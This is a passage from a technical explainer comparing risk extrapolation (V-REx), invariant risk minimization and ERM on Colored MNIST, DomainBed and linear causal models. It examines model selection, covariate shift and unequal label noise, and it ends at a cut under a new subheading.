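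These accuracies are similar to those after ERM pretraining of a well-chosen length, but Bonsai avoids having to guess that length. The equal scores with frozen features also suggest that much of the difference between V-REx and IRMv1 elsewhere comes from how they shape the features during training.

### Batch size and the choice of test domain

Another inherited setting is the use of all 50,000 images in every training step. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) compared this with batches of 1,000. Smaller batches raised IRMv1's accuracy from 67.1% to 68.3% and V-REx's from 67.4% to 68.4%. The researchers attribute the improvement to random variation between batches, which can help training escape poor local solutions.

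The smaller batches also narrowed the differences between methods. The gap between the best and worst of the seven methods tested fell from 2.5 points to 1.1, and V-REx's lead over IRMv1 fell from 0.3 points to 0.1. Small differences in rank on Colored MNIST may therefore reflect a training recipe that suits one method better than another.

These accuracies are averages over test domains with different levels of colour agreement. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues argue that a single test domain, even one very different from the training domains, can make a network look invariant when it isn't. For example, a network that uses colour backwards can score well on a domain where colour usually disagrees with the label. If the test domains are spread evenly around 50% agreement, the average equals the accuracy at 50%, where using colour in either direction doesn't help.

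### DomainBed: choosing settings on the training domains

DomainBed is a set of benchmarks with common tuning rules. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who both worked on the IRM paper, released it in 2020 and found that no method reliably beat ERM. Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on it using the most common selection rule, which picks the settings with the best accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. On Colored MNIST, ERM scored 52.0%, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%.

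DomainBed holds out each of the three domains in turn, trains on the other two and averages the three test accuracies, so these figures are not accuracies on the usual test domain. The table shows this calculation for an ideal ERM model.

| Held-out domain | Colour agreement in training | Cue that decides | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | Colour | 10% |
| 80% | 50% | Shape | 75% |
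| 90% | 45% | Shape | 75% |

The average is 53.3%, close to all three published scores. In two of the three cases, the training data includes the reversed domain, which makes colour nearly useless, so ERM relies on shape without any penalty. Only the first case tests whether a method can ignore a misleading cue. A model that used shape throughout would average 75%, so IRM and V-REx almost certainly followed colour when the 10% domain was held out.

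The selection rule alone can explain this. When the 10% domain is held out for testing, a model that follows colour scores about 85% on images held out from the training domains. The V-REx networks that succeed on the standard test score only 71.5% in training, so the rule would reject a successful V-REx run in favour of one whose penalty was too weak to have any effect. The DomainBed scores are strong evidence against choosing settings this way, but they provide little evidence of what the penalties can do with good settings.

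In principle, the same held-out images could allow a better choice of model, because a model's accuracies in the 80% and 90% domains predict its accuracy at 10% colour agreement. With 5,000 held-out images per domain, the standard error of this prediction would be about 6 points, small enough to distinguish 10% accuracy from 75%. But deciding how far to extrapolate again requires an assumption about the test domain.

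On real images, V-REx, IRM and ERM scored 77.9%, 78.1% and 77.4% on VLCS, a benchmark of four photograph collections, and 85.8%, 84.4% and 85.7% on PACS. On OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects in four styles, they scored 66.7%, 66.6% and 67.5%.

Two other selection methods also produced little difference between the penalties and ERM. Krueger and colleagues tuned on VLCS, using its test domains, and applied the same settings to PACS, where V-REx averaged 71.1%, IRM 70.9% and ERM 70.6%. To predict whether companies would gain value, they treated each year as a domain and validated on one year that they used for neither training nor testing. Average accuracy was 55.5% for V-REx, 55.3% for IRM and 54.6% for ERM, with error bars of about 5 points.

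### Choosing settings with data from the test domain

Qiao and Low used DomainBed's software but chose settings with a small validation set from the test distribution. They also tested only on the domain with 10% colour agreement. With 25% label noise, they report 39.5% for ERM, 57.8% for V-REx and 73.2% for IRMv1. These scores are not comparable with DomainBed's three-domain averages, but the gaps between methods grew from 0.3 points under training-domain selection to between 15 and 34 points.

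The IRMv1 average of 73.2% is hard to interpret because its standard error over three trials is 9.1 points. With that much spread, at least one trial must have scored above 82%. If the test labels have the usual 25% noise, a model that ignores colour can score only about 75%, so at least one of the selected networks probably relied on the reverse of the training correlation between colour and label. Selecting models on the reversed domain favours such networks, so IRMv1's lead over V-REx may be due partly to the selection rule.

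Qiao and Low also added label noise to several datasets of real images and found no clear advantage for IRMv1 or V-REx over ERM. In two of these datasets, they imitated Colored MNIST by creating two training domains with different shares of misleading images. The spurious cue's agreement with the label differed between the domains by at most a few percentage points, compared with 10 on Colored MNIST, which gave both penalties a weaker signal. The networks also started from features learned on a large image collection, so they needed less training and had less opportunity to memorise.

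### Does the success depend on knowing the answer?

One objection to the standard results is that the researchers could recognise a good model only by testing it on reversed colours. Krueger and colleagues themselves call it inappropriate to assume access to the test domain. Ramé and colleagues note that neither IRM nor V-REx significantly outperforms ERM when model selection is controlled and hyperparameter search is limited.

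Selecting a model on test images helps mainly because they show that colour will be reversed. Chance adds less. The test set has 10,000 images, so an accuracy of 68% has a standard error of about 0.5 points. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 settings in one of their searches. If all 340 were equally good, the best would score only about 1.4 points above its true accuracy by chance.

However, that information alone is not enough for ERM, which scored 39.5% in Qiao and Low's comparison with the same validation data and number of settings to choose from. The penalties make it possible to train networks that mostly ignore colour, and the test images only help to identify those networks. This is good evidence that the penalties can work as intended, but much weaker evidence that they would help someone who has no data from the new domain. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, which came closer to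 that situation, both methods stayed below 60%.

Someone who has labelled images from the new domain could also train on them. The practical case for REx or IRM would then depend on beating a model trained on both those images and the training domains, and a comparison with ERM on the training domains alone does not test that.

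## Which method copes better when the mix of inputs also changes?

The two training domains of the standard Colored MNIST contain the same mix of digits, but real domains usually differ in their inputs. For example, one hospital may see older patients than another. Krueger and colleagues expected V-REx to handle this better than IRM, and it did in their own experiments. Tests by other researchers on other datasets give much weaker support.

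### Why V-REx might have an advantage

IRM requires the label to have the same relation to the model's output in every domain. A model can meet that requirement and still do much worse in one domain than another if the inputs it handles badly are common there.

Suppose a network reads some digits perfectly but has not yet learned the others, and gives each label 50% on those. If the unlearned digits make up 10% of one domain and 90% of the other, its risks are 0.575 and 0.680 nats. As with the blurred digits discussed earlier, V-REx penalises this gap, unlike IRMv1. When the gap comes from blurred digits or noisier labels, the network has nothing more to learn, so the V-REx penalty can only do harm. In this example, the penalty puts more weight on the domain with more unlearned digits, and learning them would close the gap.

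Krueger and colleagues describe this as a matter of how a model divides its limited capacity. They imagine an input that can be 0, 1 or 2. Between domains, the label probabilities change for the value 2, and the values 0 and 1 change in frequency. When the input is 2, both REx and IRM would give its label a 50% probability. IRM would then divide the model's capacity according to how common each value was in training, as ERM does, whereas REx would divide it equally between 0 and 1, since either could be the common one in a new domain.

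### Costly and cheap inputs

An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* works through a case with numbers. Inputs are either costly or cheap, and the model has to say which. Calling a cheap input costly incurs a loss of 2, calling a costly input cheap incurs a loss of 4, and a correct answer costs nothing. The model is so limited that it can't look at the input. It can only choose a probability $g$ of answering "cheap". If a share $q$ of the inputs are costly, the risk is

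$$R_q(g) = 2(1-q)(1-g) + 4qg.$$

Suppose two training domains have $q = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$. ERM always answers "cheap" because costly inputs are rare. Group DRO does the same, since "cheap" is the best choice in both domains. The risk of this rule is $4q$, which is 0.4 and 0.8 in the training domains but would rise to 4 in a domain where every input is costly.

REx selects the $g$ that makes the two risks equal. This is $g = 1/3$, the only value at which the terms in $q$ cancel, and the risk there is 4/3 for every $q$. No other $g$ has a lower worst-case risk over all $q$, and REx gives this same answer for any two different training domains. Krueger and colleagues don't work out IRM's answer, but "always cheap" would satisfy the full IRM condition because it is optimal in both domains.

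This protection more than doubles the average training risk, from 0.6 to 1.33, and the REx rule is better than ERM's only in domains where more than a third of the inputs are high-loss. The example also depends on a model that can't see its input. A model that could see it would answer correctly every time, and ERM alone would find that model.

### When only the inputs shift

Without such a limitation, covariate shift alone gives little reason to prefer one method over another. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared IRM with ERM when the label's dependence on the full input stays fixed. If the true relation is among the candidate models, both methods converge to it, and they need similar amounts of data. For a large set of $|H|$ candidate models, their guarantees require

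$$n_{\text{ERM}} \ge \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{\text{IRM}} \ge \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4|H|}{\delta},$$

where $L$ is a bound on the loss, $\nu$ the tolerated excess risk and $\delta$ the chance of failure. With a million candidates and $\delta$ at 5%, the IRM figure is only 4% larger.

They tested this on a version of Colored MNIST without label noise. They gave each digit a random colour, then kept or discarded the image so that colour agreed with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time at test. Shape fully determines the label, so colour adds no information about it once the shape is known. IRM and ERM had similar test errors with 1,000 to 60,000 training images.

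That comparison did not include V-REx. *Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (2024) proves that V-REx and IRMv1 both learn the stable feature in a simple linear model. In that model, the label is the stable feature plus noise, and the other feature shifts between domains but is irrelevant to the label. ERM would ignore that feature too, so the proof doesn't distinguish the methods either. A useful test has to change both the mix of inputs and the reliability of a cue.

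### Three altered versions of Colored MNIST

Krueger and colleagues built three such tests. In each, colour still agrees with the label at different rates in the two training domains. A number $p$ between 0 and 0.5 controls how much the inputs differ. The two domains have the same mix at $p = 0.5$ and no inputs in common at $p = 0$, so a given group of inputs evidently makes up a share $p$ of one domain and $1 - p$ of the other.

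| Variant | What $p$ sets | Training domains at $p = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | Share of digits 0 to 4 | One has only 0 to 4, the other only 5 to 9 |
| Digit imbalance (0 and 5 removed) | Share of digits 1, 2, 6 and 7 | One has only 1, 2, 6 and 7, the other only 3, 4, 8 and 9 |
| Colour imbalance (two reds, two greens) | Share of red images in the first red, and of green images in the first green | Each has its own red and its own green |

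Class imbalance also changes how common each label is. With the usual label noise, label 0 would make up 75% of one domain and 25% of the other at $p = 0$. Digit imbalance avoids this, because each group of four contains two digits from each class. Colour imbalance changes the mix of colours, the misleading cue, but not the mix of digits.

In all three cases, the right solution is still a model that recognises every digit and ignores colour. Its risk is 0.562 in both domains, whatever the mix of inputs, and both penalties are zero. But when the domains' inputs barely overlap, a network that uses colour can also satisfy IRM, because it can tell the domain from the image and give correct probabilities in each. Its risks are still unequal, so REx penalises it.

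With the hyperparameters from the IRM paper, V-REx significantly outperformed IRM in every variant. The comparison averages three trials at each of several values of $p$. MM-REx performed less consistently than V-REx, with larger standard errors. The digit-imbalance result is a particular problem for IRM because Arjovsky and colleagues had expected it to handle a changing mix of digits.

### What the search over 340 settings supports

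Those hyperparameters came from the standard dataset, and they might have suited V-REx better on the altered ones. To check, Krueger and colleagues drew 340 random settings for each value of $p$. They varied the network's width from 128 to 4,096 units, the penalty weight from 100 to a million, and the epoch at which the penalty became strong from 50 to 250, as well as the learning rate, weight decay and training length. They then counted how often each method beat the 50% accuracy of random guessing.

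| Variant | $p$ | V-REx above chance | IRM above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0% |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 23.7% | 0% |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 2.0% | 0% |

Even the smallest of these differences is unlikely to be due to luck. The 2.0% corresponds to about seven successes, and if the methods were equally good, the chance of all seven going to V-REx would be 1 in 128. The search therefore counters the objection that IRM failed only because of one unlucky choice of settings. V-REx could still outperform IRM with each method tuned separately for every $p$.

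This result is much weaker evidence that V-REx is usable under these conditions. About 96% of the settings fail on class imbalance and 98% on colour imbalance, and finding the few that work requires test data. The threshold for success is also low, since a network with 51% accuracy would pass.

The percentages also depend on the ranges searched. A narrower range around the good settings would raise them without any change to the method. Krueger and colleagues also did not report the same $p$ for every variant. They describe the figures as examples from the low end, where IRM never beat chance.

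At high values of $p$, where the domains have similar inputs, the order reverses and IRM has more satisfactory settings than V-REx. A setting is satisfactory if its test accuracy is above chance but below its training accuracy. V-REx's test accuracy more often matched or exceeded its training accuracy, which Krueger and colleagues attribute to degenerate rules such as "not this colour".

In the idealised model of the standard dataset, V-REx has no solution that uses colour backwards, so such rules must come from finite data or from the path of training. The filter may also reject good networks that ignore colour, because their training and test accuracies would be nearly equal and chance could put the test figure slightly ahead. Part of IRM's lead at high $p$ could therefore come from networks that still rely slightly on colour, which keeps their training accuracy far enough above their test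 accuracy to pass the filter.

### Control tasks with a misleading copy of the state

Krueger and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The mix of inputs changes naturally because it depends on chance and on the agent's own behaviour. They modified two simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In walker_walk, a two-legged figure has to walk, and in finger_spin, a finger has to keep an object spinning.

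The agent observes a noisy version of the simulation's state. It also gets a clean copy of one or two of the state's numbers, multiplied by 1 in one training domain, by 2 in the other and by 3 at test. Part of its training is to predict the next three rewards from the next three actions. The clean copy is more useful for this than the noisy state, but its scale is unreliable.

REx outperformed both IRM and ERM on the two tasks, averaged over ten runs. The tuning was sounder than on Colored MNIST because the researchers chose the penalty weight and its starting point on a separate task, cartpole_swingup (a cart must swing a pole upright), and then kept those settings.

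Krueger and colleagues take the result as a sign that robustness to covariate shift outweighed any harm from unequal noise, but they did not vary the amount of shift, so the experiment can't show that this was the cause. A simplified version of the task even gives evidence against this explanation. Suppose the reward equals one state variable $s$, and a model predicts it by multiplying the scaled copy by 2/3. Its predictions are $\tfrac{2}{3}s$ and $\tfrac{4}{3}s$ in the two training domains. Both are wrong by $\tfrac{1}{3}s$, so the risks are equal and the V-REx penalty is zero. In the test domain, the model predicts $2s$, which is as bad as always predicting zero.

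IRMv1 would reject this model, because the best rescaling of its output is 1.5 in one training domain and 0.75 in the other. Krueger and colleagues' proof that REx finds the right linear model assumes three different interventions on each feature, because setting the risks equal gives a quadratic equation that can have two solutions. With only two scales in training, REx had no such guarantee, and its success may have come more from how the networks trained than from equalising the risks.

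### Independent tests

Nobody else appears to have published a rerun of the three variants or the control tasks. Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) ran the closest independent tests in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, where they studied shifts in the stable features themselves. They also give a separate reason to expect IRM to struggle. Its penalty uses a gradient averaged over the whole domain, which dilutes a failure confined to a small part of the data, so detecting it takes more samples.

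Krueger and colleagues ran one experiment on artificial data with ten stable features, ten spurious ones, five classes and four training domains. When the stable features had the same average in every domain, V-REx scored 52.5% at test and IRM 52.4%. At the largest separation between domains, V-REx scored 56.8% and IRM 54.3%. When the spread of the stable features changed instead of their averages, V-REx led by 1.2 points at the largest shift. Krueger and colleagues predicted that V-REx would lead in both cases, but the leads are smaller than their standard errors of about 3.5 and 2.2 points.

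Wong and colleagues also altered Colored MNIST. They put 65% of the 0s, 1s, 5s and 6s in one training domain, 5% in the other and the rest in the test domain, then added other digits to keep the domains the same size. The table gives test accuracy in percent over five runs, with standard errors. The researchers chose the settings using data from the test domain.

| Method | Same digit mix | Different digit mix |
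|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8 ± 2.3 | 51.1 ± 0.9 |
| IRM | 67.2 ± 2.7 | 61.3 ± 4.7 |
| V-REx | 67.4 ± 2.3 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |

V-REx lost 9.2 points when the mix changed, nearly three standard errors, while IRM lost 5.9 points, about one standard error. IRM finished 3.1 points ahead, well within the error of the comparison. These results don't show the advantage that Krueger and colleagues reported, but they don't refute it either, because the four relocated digits also had far less label noise than the others. V-REx reacts to a difference in noise as it would to a difference in learning.

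## What happens when some domains are harder to predict than others?

V-REx treats a gap between the training risks as a sign that the model relies on something unstable. This works only if a good model would have the same risk in every training domain, which generally requires the domains to be equally hard to predict. The theorems that link REx to causation depend on the same condition. When it fails, the V-REx objective can be lower for a model that uses colour than for one that uses only shape.

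### When equal risks identify the causes

A structural equation model is a list of equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention changes one or more of the equations. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* includes two theorems about when REx recovers the equation for the label $Y$. They make three assumptions:

1. The inputs include every direct cause of $Y$.
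2. The domains differ only by interventions on the inputs, so the equation for $Y$ is the same everywhere, including its noise.
3. The irreducible error is the same for every input. This is the loss that remains even if a model knows the true probabilities.

Standard Colored MNIST meets all three conditions. The digit's shape is the only cause of the label, the domains differ only in how the colour depends on the label, and every digit has the same 25% chance of a flipped label.

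The first theorem covers linear equations and squared-error loss. Suppose that for each input there are three domains, each fixing that input at a different constant. A linear model with equal risks in all these domains must have the causal coefficients, which are zero for any input that does not directly cause $Y$.

The proof works by contradiction. Let $\alpha_j$ be the difference between the true coefficient of input $X_j$ and the model's coefficient, and suppose that some of these differences are not zero. Among the inputs with a wrong coefficient, choose an $X_j$ that does not influence any of the others, directly or indirectly. If an intervention sets $X_j$ to $x$, the model's error is $\alpha_j x + S$, where $S$ collects the noise in $Y$ and the errors due to the other inputs. Changing $x$ does not affect $S$, so the risk is

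$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_j x + S)^2\big] = \alpha_j^2 x^2 + 2\alpha_j\,\mathbb{E}[S]\,x + \mathbb{E}[S^2].$$

A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so three different settings of $x$ can't all have the same risk. The difference $\alpha_j$ must therefore be zero.

An earlier method, invariant causal prediction, requires the whole distribution of errors to match across domains. Krueger and colleagues showed that matching the average squared error is enough, but their theorem needs three domains per input, or 60 for a model with 20 inputs.

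The second theorem drops the assumption of linearity and allows any structural equations and any loss that only the true probabilities minimise, such as cross-entropy. The true equation for $Y$ has the same risk in every domain because the irreducible error is the same for every input, so the mix of inputs makes no difference. Any other model must give wrong probabilities for some input $x$, so it has a higher risk than the true equation in a domain where every example is $x$. If that model's risk is the same in every domain, it must therefore be higher than the true equation's risk in all of them.

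This argument works only if there is a domain for every possible input. For images, each possible picture would need its own dataset, containing only copies of that picture, with labels drawn from the true label probabilities for it. Krueger and colleagues note that the set of domains is uncountably infinite and offer the theorem only as insight into how REx relates to causation.

Eastwood and colleagues later proved a linear result with weaker assumptions. Only the equation for $Y$ has to be linear, and the domains don't have to fix inputs at constants. Instead, they assume that no change to the causal coefficients lowers the risk by the same amount in every domain or leaves it unchanged in all of them. Among models with equal risk in every domain, the causal model then has the lowest risk. But the causal model's risk must still be the same in every domain, which they describe as necessary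 for any method that infers causes from equal risks.

### Noise in the label or in its effect

A small linear model shows what happens without that condition. Let $X_1$ cause $Y$ and let $Y$ cause $X_2$:

$$X_1 = N_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = Y + N_2.$$

The noise terms are independent, with mean zero and variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. A model that predicts $aX_1 + bX_2$ has the risk

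$$R = (a+b-1)^2\sigma_1^2 + (b-1)^2\sigma_Y^2 + b^2\sigma_2^2.$$

If only the noise variance of the effect, $\sigma_2^2$, differs between domains, the risks can be equal only if $b = 0$. The lowest risk is then at $a = 1$, so REx finds the causal model. If only the noise variance of the label, $\sigma_Y^2$, differs, equal risks require $b = 1$, and the lowest risk is at $a = 0$. REx then finds the anticausal model, which predicts $Y$ only from its effect.

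If both variances change, the two requirements conflict, and no model has equal risks unless the changes cancel. If only $\sigma_1^2$ varies, equal risks require $a + b = 1$, and the lowest risk is at $b = \sigma_Y^2/(\sigma_Y^2 + \sigma_2^2)$. This is also the ERM solution, because the relation between $Y$ and the two inputs together never changes. This mixture has a lower risk than either the purely causal or the purely anticausal model, which Eastwood and colleagues list as the solutions in this case, depending on which noise is larger.

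For a numerical example, let $\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_2^2 = 1$, and let $\sigma_Y^2$ be 0.5 in one training domain and 2 in the other. The table gives each model's risk in these domains and in two new ones.

| Model | Training, $\sigma_Y^2 = 0.5$ | Training, $\sigma_Y^2 = 2$ | New, $\sigma_Y^2 = 10$ | New, $\sigma_Y^2 = 0.5$ and $\sigma_2^2 = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal ($X_1$) | 0.50 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.50 |
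| Anticausal ($X_2$) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| ERM (0.44 $X_1$ + 0.56 $X_2$) | 0.41 | 0.70 | 2.28 | 3.19 |

Unlike REx, IRM selects the causal model here. The average of $Y$ at a given value of $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both domains, however noisy $Y$ is, so the causal model satisfies the IRM condition. The anticausal model fails because the best multiple of $X_2$ is 0.6 in one domain and 0.75 in the other. According to *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, IRM requires only the label's mean, for a given value of the features, to be the same across domains, whereas REx also requires its variance to be the same.

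Whether REx's choice is a mistake depends on the goal. Someone who wants to know what causes $Y$, perhaps to decide where to intervene, needs the causal model. Eastwood and colleagues point out that someone who wants predictable performance may prefer the anticausal model, because as the label gets noisier, its risk stays at $\sigma_2^2$ while the causal model's risk grows without limit. But this advantage lasts only while the noise in $X_2$ stays the same, as the last column of the table shows.

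The worst-case argument for IRM also depends on equal noise. Ahuja and colleagues proved that the model IRM is designed to find has the lowest possible worst-case squared error across domains. Their proof assumes that the label's variance, given the stable features, is the same constant in every domain.

### What the simulations found

Krueger and colleagues tested these predictions with larger linear simulations from the IRM paper. Each simulation has ten causes and ten effects of $Y$, and three training domains with 1,000 examples each. The table gives the average squared error in the estimated coefficients over seven trials, first for the causes and then for the effects.

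| Noise that varies | Hidden common cause | IRM | REx | REx with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of $Y$ | No | 0.001 / 0.001 | 0.001 / 0.008 | 0.816 / 1.417 |
| Effects of $Y$ | Yes | 0.004 / 0.006 | 0.004 / 0.004 | 0.915 / 1.113 |
| $Y$ itself | No | 0.005 / 0.103 | 0.039 / 19.152 | 0.771 / 1.036 |

REx and IRM were about equally accurate when the noise in the effects varied, even with a hidden variable influencing the causes, the label $Y$ and the effects. When the noise in $Y$ varied, REx's error on the effects rose to 19.2 ± 3.3, while IRM's was 0.1. In another version, the model received only mixtures of the inputs. REx's error on the causes was 0.007 when the noise in the effects varied and 7.8 when the noise in $Y$ varied, compared with 0.001 and 0.04 for IRM.

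The simulations confirm that REx fails when the label's noise varies, but its solutions differ from those in the small model. In the small model, REx sets the coefficient of the cause to zero. In the unmixed simulation, the error on the causes stayed small, and nearly all of the error was in the coefficients of the effects. With 20 coefficients and only three domains, there are many more ways to make the risks equal than in the small model.

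The last column shows the results of an attempted fix. Krueger and colleagues subtracted the variance of $Y$ in each domain from that domain's risk, as a baseline to allow for some domains being noisier. This did not solve the problem, and it made the results much worse in the cases that REx had handled well.

This may happen because the baseline removes more than noise. In the small model, the variance of $Y$ is $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_Y^2$, so subtracting it also removes the variation that $Y$ inherits from its cause. If $\sigma_1^2$ is constant, this does no harm, and the causal model becomes the best one with equal adjusted risks. But in these simulations the spread of the causes also varies between domains. If $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ rise and fall together while $\sigma_Y^2$ stays fixed, ordinary REx finds the causal model, but REx with the baseline selects the anticausal model, $a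 = 0$ and $b = 1$. The correct baseline would be $\sigma_Y^2$ alone, which is unknown in practice.

### Digits with different amounts of label noise

In classification, domains can differ in difficulty even if the label depends on the digit in the same way everywhere. Suppose half of the digit types have 10% label noise and the other half have 40%, with both kinds equally common in each class. Suppose also that the cleaner types make up 80% of the images in one training domain and 20% in the other.

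The correct shape-only model is 90% confident on the cleaner digits and 60% confident on the noisier ones. Its risk is 0.325 nats on the cleaner digits and 0.673 on the noisier ones, so its risks in the two domains are

$$0.8 \times 0.325 + 0.2 \times 0.673 = 0.395, \qquad 0.2 \times 0.325 + 0.8 \times 0.673 = 0.603.$$

V-REx penalises this model by $\beta$ times 0.0109, although the model can learn nothing more from shape. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero because its probabilities are correct for every digit, and therefore in both domains.

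A shape-only model can have equal risks here only if it does as badly on the cleaner digits as on the noisier ones. Its lowest possible risk is then 0.673 in both domains, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. It could reach this risk by lowering its confidence on the cleaner digits from 90% to 51%. Its decisions would still be correct, but slight use of colour could overturn them.

V-REx can narrow the gap in risk between the domains more easily by using colour. In the next table, colour matches the label in 80% of images in the easier domain and 90% in the harder one, regardless of the digit. The penalties are shown before they are multiplied by β or λ.

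| Model | Risk, easier domain | Risk, harder domain | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only, correct | 0.395 | 0.603 | 0.0109 | 0 |
| Colour only, fitted to pooled data | 0.509 | 0.336 | 0.0075 | 0.0150 |
| Colour and shape, fitted to pooled data | 0.305 | 0.294 | 0.00003 | 0.0022 |

The colour-only model has a lower average risk and a lower V-REx penalty than the shape-only model, so it scores better under V-REx at every β. The model that uses both cues scores better still. Colour is most reliable in the domains where the digits are least reliable, so the two differences almost cancel and the V-REx penalty nearly vanishes. Under IRMv1, the shape-only model scores better than the model that uses both cues once λ reaches about 180.

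If colour is instead more reliable in the easier domain, the two differences add up and the penalty for the model that uses both cues rises to 0.0134. The colour-only model still has a penalty of 0.0075 and beats the shape-only model at every β.

It matters whether the cue is stronger in the harder or the easier domains, because the covariance term in Wang, He and Cui's theory favours using a cue that is stronger in the harder ones. If the cue is stronger in the easier domains, V-REx can remove it completely with a finite penalty, which it can't do when the domains are equally hard. By the same formula, a larger penalty would reward the model for using the cue backwards.

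In the training gradient for the shape-only model above, the weight on the easier domain turns negative once β exceeds about 10. At β = 100, the weights are about −9 on the easier domain and 11 on the harder one, so training makes this correct model worse on the domain with cleaner digits. Penalties of this size are normal, since *Understanding Domain Generalization* reports that the better-performing models tend to have penalty weights above 100.

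Noise that varies with the input is also common in real data, since cases near the boundary between two classes are usually the hardest. Wong and colleagues simulated this with a label that depends on whether a stable feature plus some noise is above zero. The feature's standard deviation is 2 in one training domain and 0.5 in the other, so the second domain has many more cases near the boundary. The correct rule is right about 85% of the time in the first domain and 65% in the second. V-REx did not learn that rule and relied partly on a spurious feature. The researchers used a penalty weight of only 1 because larger values led to what they call "an absurd solution".

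Wong and colleagues also calculated penalties for their altered Colored MNIST, in which the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6 have 5% label noise and the others 25%. When both training domains had the same mix of digits, the V-REx penalty was zero for the shape-only model and 0.0054 for the colour-only model. When most of the cleaner digits were in one domain, the penalties were 0.0011 for shape and 0.0004 for colour, and the shape-only model also had a higher penalty than a model that used both cues.

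This explains V-REx's 9-point drop in accuracy on that dataset better than the change in digits alone does. IRMv1 does not penalise the correct model there, but that doesn't guarantee that training will find it, and IRMv1 did not clearly beat V-REx.

### When the same digit is noisier in one domain

IRM loses its advantage if the label noise for a given digit differs between domains. Suppose one hospital's labels are wrong 10% of the time and another's 40% of the time, for every kind of case. In a regression problem, extra noise with an average of zero would leave the label's mean unchanged. But a binary label that is 1 with probability $p$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so more flips also pull the mean towards one half.

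In a version of Colored MNIST with these flip rates, an image of a 7 would have label 1 with probability 0.9 in one domain and 0.6 in the other. The shape-only model is no longer invariant, because no single probability is correct in both domains. Fitted to the pooled data, it gives the more likely label a probability of 0.75, and its risk is 0.398 in the first domain and 0.727 in the second. Its V-REx penalty is 0.0272 and its IRMv1 penalty is 0.0543.

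Both penalties are more than three times those of the colour-only model, which are 0.0075 and 0.0150 if colour agreement is still 80% and 90%. Both methods treat shape as the less stable feature, which is correct given the training data, because shape's agreement with the label changes by 30 percentage points and colour's by 10. It cannot be inferred from the data that faulty labelling caused the change for shape and a spurious cue caused the change for colour.

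For a binary label, a stable mean implies a stable variance, so the distinction that *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* draws between them disappears. In classification, IRM has an advantage only when some inputs are noisier than others and the mix of inputs changes between domains, but each input has the same label probabilities in every domain.

### Correcting for difficulty

Krueger and colleagues thought a suitable variant of REx might tolerate unequal noise, but left it to future work. Wong and colleagues' method, weighted risk invariance (WRI), gives the domains the same mix of stable features before comparing their risks. It multiplies each example's loss by how common that example's stable features are in the other domain, then penalises the squared difference between the two weighted risks.

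In the example with two levels of label noise, the cleaner digits get a weight of 0.2 in the easier domain and 0.8 in the harder one, and the noisier digits get the reverse. The weighted risk of the correct shape-only model is then the same in both:

$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.325 + 0.2 \times 0.8 \times 0.673 = 0.160.$$

The colour-only model's weighted risks are 0.163 and 0.108, so WRI still penalises it. Wong and colleagues proved that if a linear model has equal weighted risks in every domain, and there are more domains than spurious features, then its coefficients on those features are zero, except for degenerate choices of weights.

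The weights depend on the stable features, which the method is meant to find, so WRI alternates between training the predictor and estimating how common its current features are in each domain. Wong and colleagues give no guarantee that this converges to the right answer. The comparison also covers only inputs that occur in both domains, because all others get a weight of zero. WRI assumes that a given digit has the same label probabilities everywhere, so it can't correct for a hospital with less reliable labels.

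On the altered Colored MNIST, WRI reached 75.1% accuracy when each domain had the same digit mix and 74.7% when the mixes differed, while V-REx dropped from 67.4% to 58.2%. A model that recognised every digit correctly would score about 83% and 82%. The settings for both methods were chosen using data from the test domain.

WRI's advantage largely disappeared on five collections of real images from DomainBed. The researchers trained classifiers on features from an ERM network, again using test-domain data to choose settings. Average accuracy was 62.5% for WRI, 62.0% for ERM, 61.0% for V-REx and 60.1% for IRM. Most of the spread comes from DomainNet, a collection of six image styles, where ERM scored 33.5%, V-REx 26.6% and IRM 22.7%. Averaged over the other four collections, all four methods are within one point of each other. Either unequal difficulty matters little in those collections or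 WRI does not correct for it well there.

*Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label* (2024) proposes a different repair for domains that differ in their inherent noise, which is to equalise the correlation between the model's output and the label across domains, instead of the risk. In the small linear model, the average product of $X_1$ and $Y$ is $\sigma_1^2$, whatever the noise in $Y$, so a penalty on differences in this product would not penalise the causal model, whereas V-REx does. The paper also proves that Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains, can fail in this setting because the noise changes that variance too.

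An average product still depends on the mix of inputs. It would change with $\sigma_1^2$ in the linear model, and in the digit example it would be higher in the domain with more cleaner digits. Matching it across domains could therefore help in a regression problem where the label noise varies, but it would still penalise the correct shape-only model when the domains contain different shares of clean and noisy digits.

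## Can a model satisfy either penalty and still use colour?

Yes, a model can have zero IRMv1 penalty and still rely on colour more heavily than ERM does, if digit shape is more reliable than it is in the standard dataset. V-REx penalises that model because its risk differs between domains. But if the images contain two misleading cues instead of one, a model can use both and have zero penalty under either method.

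### A model that passes the scale test

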